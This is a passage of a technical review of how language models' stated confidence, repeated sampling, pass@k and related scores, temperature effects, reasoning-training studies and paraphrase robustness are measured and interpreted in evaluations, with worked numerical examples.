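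Stated confidence has other weaknesses. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, which leaves little room to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence was informative in both models tested, but that rewording the request shifted it enough to change decisions based on a cut-off, even when the answer stayed the same.

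### Overconfident on hard tests, underconfident on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and 79% of their answers were correct.

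That average combines opposite errors. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where their average score was 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, all except the small Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident. Psychologists have observed the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the "hard-easy effect". One explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. If accuracy falls from 95% to 55% on harder questions while confidence falls only from 85% to 75%, a model goes from 10 points underconfident to 20 points overconfident.

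Trivia and logic differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues wrote a test, LifeEval, in which only difficulty varies. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. The models' stated confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%. A model's average overconfidence on a cognitive test therefore depends heavily on how hard the test is, and comparing overconfidence between tests of different difficulty can mislead.

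The five reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than the six chat models. Their calibration error averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and their stated confidence correlated more strongly with the actual probability (0.94, compared with 0.48). Some of the chat models were also older or smaller, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

Reasoning models' advantage does not seem to extend to long tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that they were no better than other models, and sometimes worse, at predicting their success on tasks with many steps. Every model tested was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% chance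 of success and succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the attempt tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though not always significantly. *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026) still found overconfidence in all eight models it tested as embodied agents, which act on their surroundings.

### Asking a model to think again

Pawitan and Holmes tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2, all from 2024, would keep their answers when challenged. They set the temperature to 0 and used 187 questions about causes, 250 about logical fallacies and 46 statistical puzzles. After each answer they wrote "Please think again carefully", whether or not the answer was right.

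On the questions about causes, GPT-4o kept 83% of its answers, GPT-4 Turbo 39% and Mistral only 13%. In another version, the researchers first asked for a confidence score and then explained that they always ask for a double-check. GPT-4o and Mistral then kept 98% of their answers and GPT-4 Turbo 65%. Mistral's confidence in the same answers is very unlikely to have risen that much. A request to think again may imply that the answer was wrong, so whether a model keeps its answer may depend partly on how it interprets the request.

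Kept answers were more often right than changed ones, but challenging Mistral did very little to identify which of its original answers were doubtful. When it changed its answer on the questions about causes and fallacies, the new answer was right only about a third of the time. Each of these questions had two possible answers, so the original answer must have been right about two-thirds of the time, which is close to Mistral's overall accuracy.

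The models' other expressions of confidence were also inconsistent. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave a score of 100 to every answer about fallacies, though no model got more than 70% of them right. On the questions about causes, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time when it gave a score of at least 95 and 60% when it gave less, while GPT-4 Turbo was right about equally often in both cases (72% and 71%). When asked for fair betting odds on the same task, GPT-4o offered even odds, which would imply 50% confidence, on 55% of its answers. Pawitan and Holmes conclude that these models had no internally coherent sense of confidence.

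Later work is less discouraging. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) gave models another model's advice rather than just asking them to reconsider. The models tended to stick to their first choice even when the advice opposed it, but lower initial confidence made them more likely to change it.

### One answer, or the model's chances on the item?

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things a request for confidence can mean. Response calibration compares confidence with whether a particular answer is right. Capability calibration compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the item, μ, which is the share of right answers the model would give over infinitely many runs of the same prompt. "Capability" here means success on a single item under given settings, which is much narrower than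 a capacity such as reasoning about other minds.

If a model gives the same answer on every run, μ is either 0 or 1 and the two targets coincide. They come apart when answers vary. Suppose that a model gets an item right on 70% of runs and gives a confidence of 0.70. As an estimate of μ this is perfect, with a Brier score of zero. Scored against single answers, it averages 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A judge who gave 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one would get the reverse result: zero against single answers, and 0.21 against μ. The general relation, averaged over items, is:

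capability Brier score = expected response Brier score − average of μ(1 − μ)

The last term is the variance of correctness from run to run, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in the example. If Model C's ten answers came from ten runs of one item, its flat 70% would be the best available estimate of its chance of getting that item right, even though it could not help anyone pick out the wrong answers. This estimate is usually closer to what researchers need when they study a capacity, while someone who has to act on one answer needs a judgement of that answer.

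Yang and colleagues estimated μ from 100 runs per question for three open-weight models on seven sets of questions. They asked each model how likely it was to answer correctly, without showing it an answer. The results depended strongly on the model. gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.02 on competition maths and 0.19 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, while random numbers would have scored about 0.3 on both. Qwen3-8B scored 0.47 on SimpleQA, worse than random numbers. Its score improved to 0.03 after the researchers rescaled its confidence using questions with known answers, so much of the error came from its overall level of confidence.

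Anyone who knows the subject can judge whether an answer is right, but predicting how often a particular model will be right seems to require knowing something about that model.

### Self-knowledge or a guess at difficulty?

The main doubt, which Kadavath and colleagues raised in a footnote, is that a model trained to predict its own success might be learning to judge how hard a question is in general. Obscure names and long calculations make a question look hard to anyone, so a model could state low confidence because of them without using any information about itself.

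Delegation experiments are meant to tell the two apart without asking the model how confident it is. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a report on the online forum LessWrong, describes a game in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, with the goal of getting as many right answers as possible as a team. The prompt includes a record of earlier questions that shows how good the teammate is. The model has already taken the whole test alone, so the researcher can check whether it passes the teammate the questions it got wrong.

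On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, eight of 11 models raised their accuracy by choosing which questions to answer, but only two did so on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Format explained much of the gap, since several models that had failed on SimpleQA succeeded when its questions came with answer options. Some models also skipped too many questions or too few, which can hide an ability to tell which ones they can answer. The correlation between a model's choices and its earlier results was at most 0.32, where 1 would be perfect.

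Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, repeated the game with more models and controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic, question length and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. Many models' choices still correlated with their own earlier results, and more strongly in newer models, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3. Choices correlated somewhat more strongly with the models' earlier answer probabilities, at nearly 0.5 for the best model.

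The same data also give reasons for doubt. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted whether a model would pass a question to its teammate did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models passed questions with numerical answers to their teammate more often, although they were better than average at them. A model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer, combined with the other visible cues, often predicted its choices at least as well as its own record did. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher with its teammate than the better of the two would have scored alone.

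In a second game, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer was wrong, without showing it to them, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model has to work out what it would have said. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. However, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers in ways that random choice, deliberately implausible answers and added noise could not explain.

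Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, make a stronger case that models act on an internal signal. They used GPT-4o's answer probabilities to measure its confidence on 1,000 factual questions with four options, then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. This confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording did. In all four models they analysed, adding the model's stated confidence improved the prediction further, although stated confidence was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

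Kumaran and colleagues also altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B while it answered. Pushing it towards the pattern typical of high confidence cut abstention to 7.0%, and pushing it the other way raised abstention to 66.5%. They had derived these patterns partly from the model's confidence in abstaining, so the push may have acted directly on the choice to abstain as well as on confidence in the answers. The experiments show that confidence guides behaviour, but a model could also act on mistaken confidence. They found no sign that Gemma had privileged access to whether its answers were correct.

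A more direct test is whether a model predicts its own success better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil et al., 2025) found that it generally does not. Llama3-70B was trained to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer MMLU questions correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to predict Llama3-70B's success, was right 78.2% of the time. But Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have done about as well, and this comparison could easily miss a small advantage for the model predicting itself. The results were similar with other models and without training.

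Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suggest why such an advantage is hard to see. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's success from its own internal activity or from another model's. The three models they compared, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so one model's activity predicted another's success well. Where two models' results differed, a model's own activity predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's activity did on factual questions, but no better on maths questions. Kadavath and colleagues had also seen a small advantage when they compared two models trained on different data.

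Probes show what information a model contains, but the model may not use that information when someone asks how sure it is. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour fitted other models about as well as they fitted the models that gave them. The descriptions changed very little when the researchers asked again, so random variation in the replies does not explain the result.

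Stated confidence therefore seems to be mostly an estimate of how hard a question is. It also depends somewhat on the model's own state, most clearly for remembered facts. A researcher can check this for a particular cognitive test by asking a second model how likely the first is to get each item right. If the second model's estimates separate the first model's right and wrong answers as well as the first model's own estimates do, even on items that only one of the two models gets right, the researcher has no reason to treat the stated confidence as self-knowledge.

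## What is learned by sampling the same item many times?

A researcher who cannot rely on a model's stated confidence can run the item many times and count the right answers. The meaning of the count depends on the temperature and how the researcher turns the runs into a score.

### What temperature does to an answer

Dividing every token's score by the temperature T also divides the log odds by T. Model A's probability for "Dana" is therefore 0.60 at temperature 0.5, 0.55 at 1 and 0.525 at 2, and it never falls below 0.50. When there are only two candidate answers, each one word long, temperature changes how often the model is right without changing which answer is more likely.

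The calculation fails when the model writes a trace before answering, because the temperature then applies to every token of the trace, and the answer depends on the trace. Suppose a model can open its trace in four ways. The most probable opening, at 0.40, always leads to "Maya", and the other three, at 0.20 each, always lead to "Dana". The model answers "Dana" on 60% of runs at temperature 1, 43% at 0.5 and 68% at 2, and under greedy decoding it always answers "Maya". A real trace contains thousands of such choices, so researchers have to measure the success rate at another temperature rather than calculate it.

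A high temperature can also make the reasoning trace incoherent. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave 100 multiple-choice questions to nine models released between 2022 and 2024, ten times each. Average accuracy did not change significantly for any model between temperatures 0 and 1. They tested higher temperatures only on GPT-3.5, whose accuracy dropped above 1 and reached zero at about 1.6, where its text was incoherent.

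Accuracy on single items can change with temperature even when the average does not. In a larger test of GPT-3.5, accuracy on individual problems differed significantly between temperature 0 and higher settings on two of the ten question sets, while the overall average stayed about the same. At temperature 0 the model tended to get a problem right on all ten runs or on none. GPT-3.5 is outdated, but the same pattern could mislead anyone who draws conclusions from a few items at a single temperature.

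### From runs to a score

If a model gets an item right on c of n runs, its estimated success rate p is c/n. The 14 right answers in 20 runs from the earlier example give 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.48 to 0.85, so even 20 runs cannot rule out that the model is guessing between two names. (This success rate is also what confidence should match under capability calibration.)

Researchers derive two opposite scores from p. One is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is right. The other requires all k to be right:

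pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

all k right = p^k

If a model's success rate on an item is 0.90, its pass@10 is almost 1, but its chance of getting all ten samples right is only about 35%. Pass@10 makes sense when there is a way to pick out the right answer afterwards, such as running automatic tests on a computer program. The chance of getting all ten right is closer to what people usually mean when they say that someone can do something.

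Programming is where pass@k became popular. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model, on 164 problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. They also showed that putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives a biased estimate. Suppose that p is 0.50 and a researcher draws two samples to estimate pass@2, which is really 0.75. The formula returns 0, 0.75 or 1, depending on whether zero, one or two samples were right, and these average only 0.625. The unbiased estimator instead counts how many of the possible sets of k samples, among the n drawn, contain no right answer:

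pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two right answers in 20 runs, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − C(18, 5) / C(20, 5) = 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 0.45. The estimate of the chance that all k answers are right is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where c is the number of right answers in n runs. Both estimates need at least k independent runs.

The best sampling temperature depends on the metric. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since varied attempts help when only one of many has to succeed.

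### Half right everywhere, or always right on half

On tests with few possible answers, pass@k quickly becomes uninformative as k grows. Blind guessing among four options gives a pass@10 of 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. The model's pass@k reached 100% with 8,192 samples per problem.

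A proposed score called Cover@τ is the share of items with a success rate of at least τ. The table shows it for two invented models and for blind guessing.

| | Right half the time on every item | Always right on half the items | Guessing among four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| pass@10 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| All ten right | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.000001 |
| Cover@0.2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
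| Cover@0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first two models have the same average accuracy, although the first may be guessing on every item while the second reliably answers half of them correctly. The first scores higher on pass@10, and the second scores higher on the strict score. τ has to be well above the accuracy expected from guessing, or a model that guesses will appear to cover the whole test, as the last column shows.

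Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, is a weighted average over thresholds from 0 to 1 of the share of items whose success rate exceeds each threshold. At k = 1, every threshold counts equally. At k = 100, more than 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.05, so pass@100 mostly reflects how many items the model gets right at least occasionally. The choice of score can change which model looks better. In one study, copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with several algorithms were tested on five kinds of maths problem that differed from the training problems. Two of the algorithms, GRPO and GSPO, had almost the same pass@1 (17.9% and 18.0%). The copies trained with GRPO solved 22.7% of the problems at least 20% of the time,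 compared with 20.3% for GSPO. But GSPO did better on problems solved at least 80% of the time, with 15.4% compared with 12.0% for GRPO.

### Agreement as a sign of confidence

Unlike the scores so far, agreement among the samples can be measured without knowing the right answer. In self-consistency, the researcher takes the most common answer as the model's answer and can treat its share of the samples as a measure of confidence. Voting amplifies the model's existing tendency, whether right or wrong. A majority vote over 101 samples from Model A would be right about 84% of the time, compared with 55% for a single sample. If the model's probability of answering "Dana" were 0.45 instead, the vote would be right only 16% of the time.

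Free-text answers need an extra step, because two samples can give the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) lays out one version of the procedure. It draws five answers and has another model judge, for each pair, whether each answer implies the other. If so, the two go into the same group, as "sofa" and "couch" would in the earlier example. With p_c as the share of samples in group c, the entropy is:

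semantic entropy = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

The entropy is zero when all the samples agree and grows as they spread over more groups. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which five samples of a multiple-choice answer were D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.922 bits. Yet the token probabilities of the model's answer "D" indicated complete certainty. The two measurements can hardly come from the same settings, because a model that gave "D" a probability above 0.999 would almost never produce such varied answers. The samples probably came from a higher temperature or were generated after different text, which is a reason to report the settings along with any entropy.

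Semantic entropy detects answers that are wrong and arbitrary, as Farquhar and colleagues designed it to. It does much worse on errors that a model makes every time. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.58. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites 2025 results in which the AUROC was 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when all 15 samples gave the same wrong answer. The paper itself finds that reasoning makes errors more consistent, so agreement between samples may be a poorer guide for reasoning models than for earlier chat models.

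Some training methods already depend on agreement between samples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) uses low entropy to choose which of a model's own majority answers to train on. An error that the model makes consistently would pass this filter, and training would reinforce it.

### Does reasoning training add ability?

Reasoning models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains them on problems with checkable answers and makes successful attempts more probable. Researchers have tried to determine with pass@k whether this training adds a new competence or only improves performance by making an existing capacity more reliable.

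Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. They concluded that RLVR makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce but does not create new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's traces, raised pass@k at every k they tried.

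Some of the right answers could be lucky guesses. Answers to AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the traces behind right answers to the hardest problems the base model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 24 out of 25 had at least one sound trace, and on AIME 2024 five out of six did, leaving out one ambiguous case. They also found the same crossing in programming, where a guess will almost never pass the tests.

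Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, graded the traces on a larger scale. Their score, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version, and had a smaller model check every trace several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model now stayed ahead up to K = 1,024. The difference was small on two easier sets, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which they attributed to training on maths problems with whole-number answers.

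They also offer a reason why rewarding answers alone should improve reasoning. If sound traces reach right answers more often than unsound ones, training on right answers raises the share of sound traces. They admit this assumption can fail, for instance when a bias in the model happens to produce the right answer.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on who checked the traces. Yue and colleagues read traces by hand for very few AIME problems. Wen and colleagues covered both competitions using an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, which sometimes gave conflicting verdicts when it judged the same trace more than once. They confirmed some of its verdicts on hard problems by hand.

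Both sides had assumed that the pass@k curves cross. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) points out that pass@k estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each k cannot show that two curves really cross. To count a crossing as real, he required the trained model to be significantly ahead at a small k and significantly behind at a larger one. At the usual limits on response length, only one of nine public RLVR models met this standard. It did so narrowly, and it failed after a correction for multiple tests.

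The length limit alone could change whether a model fell behind its base model as k increased. On the same 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR-1.5B did not fall behind with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, seemed to at 16,000 but without statistical support, and clearly did at 32,000. The base model writes longer traces, and 30.6% of its attempts reached the lowest limit, compared with 12.2% of DeepScaleR's. On 1,060 new competition problems with the highest limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model somewhere between k = 11 and k = 63, but two 7-billion-parameter models did not.

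Yang also traced where the losses came from. In one pair of models, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Across the models he studied, success rates on hard problems rose on average, and the deficit at large k came from the 2% to 3% of previously solvable problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Self-consistency would rate those answers as highly confident. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds that the losses are concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves, within its mathematical model of the training, that once the language model's strategies have specialised, any update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on some problem.

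The pass@k curves therefore cross for some models but not others, which is too little evidence for a general claim that RLVR adds no ability. A high pass@k also doesn't show that the base model already had the ability. A model that produces one sound solution in 500 attempts, and cannot identify which one it is, has less ability than a trained model that solves the problem four times out of five. All the models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest current models.

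### Are samples like participants?

Running a model 100 times is not equivalent to testing 100 people on the same item, as Brousse and Radpour (2026) show in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*. They had 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B rate a person's ability from 1 to 5 after reading a sentence with "even" or "only", like "Even Mike can bake a cake". The model rated each of 60 sentences 20 times with each of four layouts of the response scale, at temperature 1, for 4,800 ratings in all.

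People gave an average rating of 2.07 after "even" and 4.31 after "only". The model averaged 1.41 after "even" and gave a 5 every time after "only". When Brousse and Radpour varied the temperature from 0 to 2 on some of the items, the answers hardly changed. This can happen when the log odds strongly favour one answer. If the log odds of that answer over its only serious alternative are 10 at temperature 1, they are still 5 at temperature 2, and the model gives the favoured answer more than 99% of the time.

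Brousse and Radpour describe differences between runs as noise around one fixed judgement, whereas differences between people reflect different readings of the sentence. A significance test that treats 4,800 ratings as if they came from separate participants will produce tiny error bars, but those describe one model's answers to 60 sentences. Raising the temperature would not fix this, even if it spread the answers out, because the spread might not match the variety among people.

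Reasoning can make answers vary more. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, AAAI 2026) gave personality questionnaires to models with and without reasoning at temperature 0.6. Answers to the same question varied more with reasoning in the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models, and more with higher reasoning effort in the GPT-OSS models. Perplexity generally fell in GPT-OSS and Qwen3, so confidence in each answer rose even as answers became less consistent across runs. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification each time and then answers accordingly.

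But each of their runs put the questions in a new order and kept the earlier answers in the conversation, so part of the variation comes from the order. The result seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning makes errors more consistent. This may be because different traces can converge on the same answer to a maths problem, even a wrong one, but have no such answer to converge on for a statement like "I see myself as someone who is talkative".

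### Variation at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical runs. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The best and worst runs on a task differed in accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. On 100 college maths questions, GPT-4o had a median accuracy of 69%. It got 88% of the questions right at least once in ten runs, but 44% right every time. Longer outputs varied more, which makes sense because one changed token can alter everything after it.

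The differences probably come from the servers rather than the models. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs were identical. They suspect that commercial servers introduce the differences, for example by processing many users' requests together. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, also got repeatable answers from a small Llama 3 model on a local computer, but no combination of settings made every hosted model repeatable. They also found a small but significant difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo as hosted by Microsoft and by OpenAI (83.3% and 84.0% on the same questions). All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but servers still share their hardware among users, so a single run of a newer model at temperature 0 deserves the same caution.

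### Why more samples cannot replace more items

Suppose a test has m items drawn at random from a larger pool, w wordings of each item, and n samples of each wording. If the draws are independent, the variance of the average score has three parts:

Var(score) = σ²_item / m + σ²_wording / (m·w) + σ²_sampling / (m·w·n)

Here σ²_item is the variance of the success rate between items, σ²_wording is its variance between wordings of the same item, and σ²_sampling is the variance between runs, which is the average of p(1 − p). Drawing more samples shrinks only the last part, while adding items shrinks all three.

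For a model that is right 70% of the time overall, the three variances add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Say they are 0.09 for items, 0.02 for wording and 0.10 for sampling. The table gives the standard error of the score, which is the square root of the score's variance, in percentage points.

| Items | Wordings of each | Samples of each wording | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 6.5 |
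| 50 | 1 | 100 | 5,000 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 5,000 | 4.3 |
| 500 | 1 | 10 | 5,000 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.6 |

Taking a hundred times as many samples of the same 50 items reduces the standard error by just over a quarter. With 50 items, the standard error cannot fall below 4.2 points, however many samples and wordings the researcher adds. Yang derives a similar formula, without the term for wording, for the difference between two models' pass@k. In his simulations of one comparison, about a million attempts had an 88% chance of detecting a real deficit when spread over 4,000 problems, and a 49% chance when spread over 1,000.

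Repeated samples are still necessary for anything that concerns single items. With one sample of each, a researcher cannot tell the model that is right half the time on every item from the one that is always right on half of them. They are also enough if the question is only how the model would score on the same test again, because the items are then fixed and their part of the variance drops out. Blackwell and colleagues calculate a range for that case. If n repeats of the whole test have a mean score x̄ and a standard deviation s, the mean of n′ future repeats should fall, with 95% probability, within:

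x̄ ± t · s · √(1/n + 1/n′)

where t is about 2 when n is large. At temperature 0 with a fixed seed, three repeats were usually enough to bring the width of this range down to one percentage point. It says nothing about how the model would do on new items of the same kind, which is normally what a researcher studying a capacity wants to know.

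## What does it mean when a reworded item gets a different answer?

Wording adds its own variance to a score, and repeating an item in the same words doesn't measure it. This is one reason to write many versions of a prompt; de Langis and colleagues used 30. The meaning of a changed answer depends on what the researcher changed.

### Paraphrases, formats and altered items

The table gives three new versions of the invented item about Dana, Ruth and Maya.

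| Version | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Dana is older than Ruth, and Ruth is older than Maya. Of Dana and Maya, the older one is | Dana |
| Paraphrase | Maya is younger than Ruth, and Ruth is younger than Dana. Of Dana and Maya, the older one is | Dana |
| Change of format | The original, followed by "(1) Maya (2) Dana. Reply with a number." | 2 |
| Altered item | Dana is younger than Ruth, and Ruth is younger than Maya. Of Dana and Maya, the older one is | Maya |

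A paraphrase tests whether the model's answer depends on the item's meaning or its exact wording. Changing the format tests whether the model can give its answer in the required form, an auxiliary demand, and whether the scoring program can recognise that answer. An altered item, such as a false-belief story with one crucial detail changed, tests whether the model works out the answer afresh. A model that has memorised the answer "Dana" will get the altered item in the table wrong.

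These categories overlap. The paraphrase in the table requires the model to know that "younger" reverses "older", which takes a little reasoning. Altering an item can also make it harder, in which case a drop in accuracy does not show that the model had memorised the original.

### Writing paraphrases and checking them

A paraphrase is useful for this purpose only if it asks the same question as the original. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, filtered their paraphrases with this in mind. They had GPT-4.1 mini reword factual questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and maths problems from GSM8K and MATH-500, following either a structural tip, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal or inquisitive. A program discarded any paraphrase that shared at least 80% of its words with the original. They kept a remaining paraphrase only if GPT-4.1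 mini judged that it asked for exactly the same information as the original, and a model trained to recognise entailment found that each question implied the other.

Five people also judged about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the filters on 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs and 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs. Each GSM8K problem had more than eight paraphrases on average, so if 7.6% of paraphrases changed the meaning, independently of one another, nearly half the problems would have at least one faulty paraphrase. This would most affect scores that require the model to answer every version correctly.

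### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and six sizes of Qwen 3, with settings meant to give the same output every time. Rewording usually changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the GSM8K problems as originally worded and 89.7% on average across wordings, but its results differed between wordings on 15% of the problems. Qwen 3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wording and by majority vote over all wordings, yet the two results differed on 23% of the questions.

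Some of these differences were between a wrong answer and no answer. Answers to the factual questions were labeled correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA, Qwen 3 1.7B got conflicting labels on 47% of questions although its accuracy was only about 1%, so most of the conflicts must have been between incorrect and not attempted.

Faulty paraphrases probably explain some of the rest. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, the original result and the majority result differed on 2.0% of problems for GPT-4.1, down from 3.1%, and on 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, down from 2.7%. For GPT-3.5 the figure stayed at about 13%. Stricter filtering removed between a third and a half of this inconsistency in the two GPT-4.1 models, so the researchers' conclusion that it leaves their findings unchanged holds for the weaker models but not for these two.

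The researchers call the share of questions a model gets right under at least one wording its latent capability, and the share it gets right under every wording its reliable capability. These scores resemble pass@k and the all-k-right score, with wordings in place of samples, and a single success among many wordings is similarly weak evidence of ability. To recover the latent knowledge, they had models paraphrase SimpleQA questions before answering, and six of seven models then got more right. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so it mainly declined to answer less often. GPT-4.1 gained 2.4 points with almost no extra errors, which is better evidence of recovered knowledge, though the gain is small.

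### Both right, both wrong, or only one right

Average accuracy hides these changes because it scores each version of an item separately. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, score the versions in pairs. In their view, a model has a competence only if it applies the same rule correctly to problems of any size and in any equivalent wording. A finite test can show that a model fails this condition, but cannot prove that the model always meets it.

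Their items describe people standing in a line. Each item lists n names and n − 1 comparisons between neighbours, in shuffled order, such as "Mark is in front of Anna". It then asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other, and the model replies yes or no. The equivalent version turns some comparisons round, so that the example becomes "Anna is behind Mark", and shuffles the names and comparisons again. Jiang and Zhai tested 200 pairs at each of nine lengths, from 4 to 1,024 people. Every pair has one of three outcomes:

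- R is the share of pairs with both answers right.
- D is the share with both answers wrong.
- U is the share with exactly one answer right.

The three add up to one, and they give both the average score and the consistency of the answers:

mean accuracy = R + U/2

invariance = R + D

At 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered both versions correctly on 56.8% of the pairs (R), only one version on 32.7% (U), and neither on 10.5% (D). Its mean accuracy was therefore about 73% and its invariance 67.3%.

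R cannot be calculated from the accuracy on each version. If a model gets 70% right on both, R can be anywhere from 40%, if it never gets both versions of a pair wrong, to 70%, if it gets both right or both wrong in every pair. Across all lengths, GPT-5 mini scored 70.0% on the original versions and 72.0% on the equivalent ones, but its R was 54.6%. In 278 pairs it got only the original version right, and in 314 only the equivalent one.

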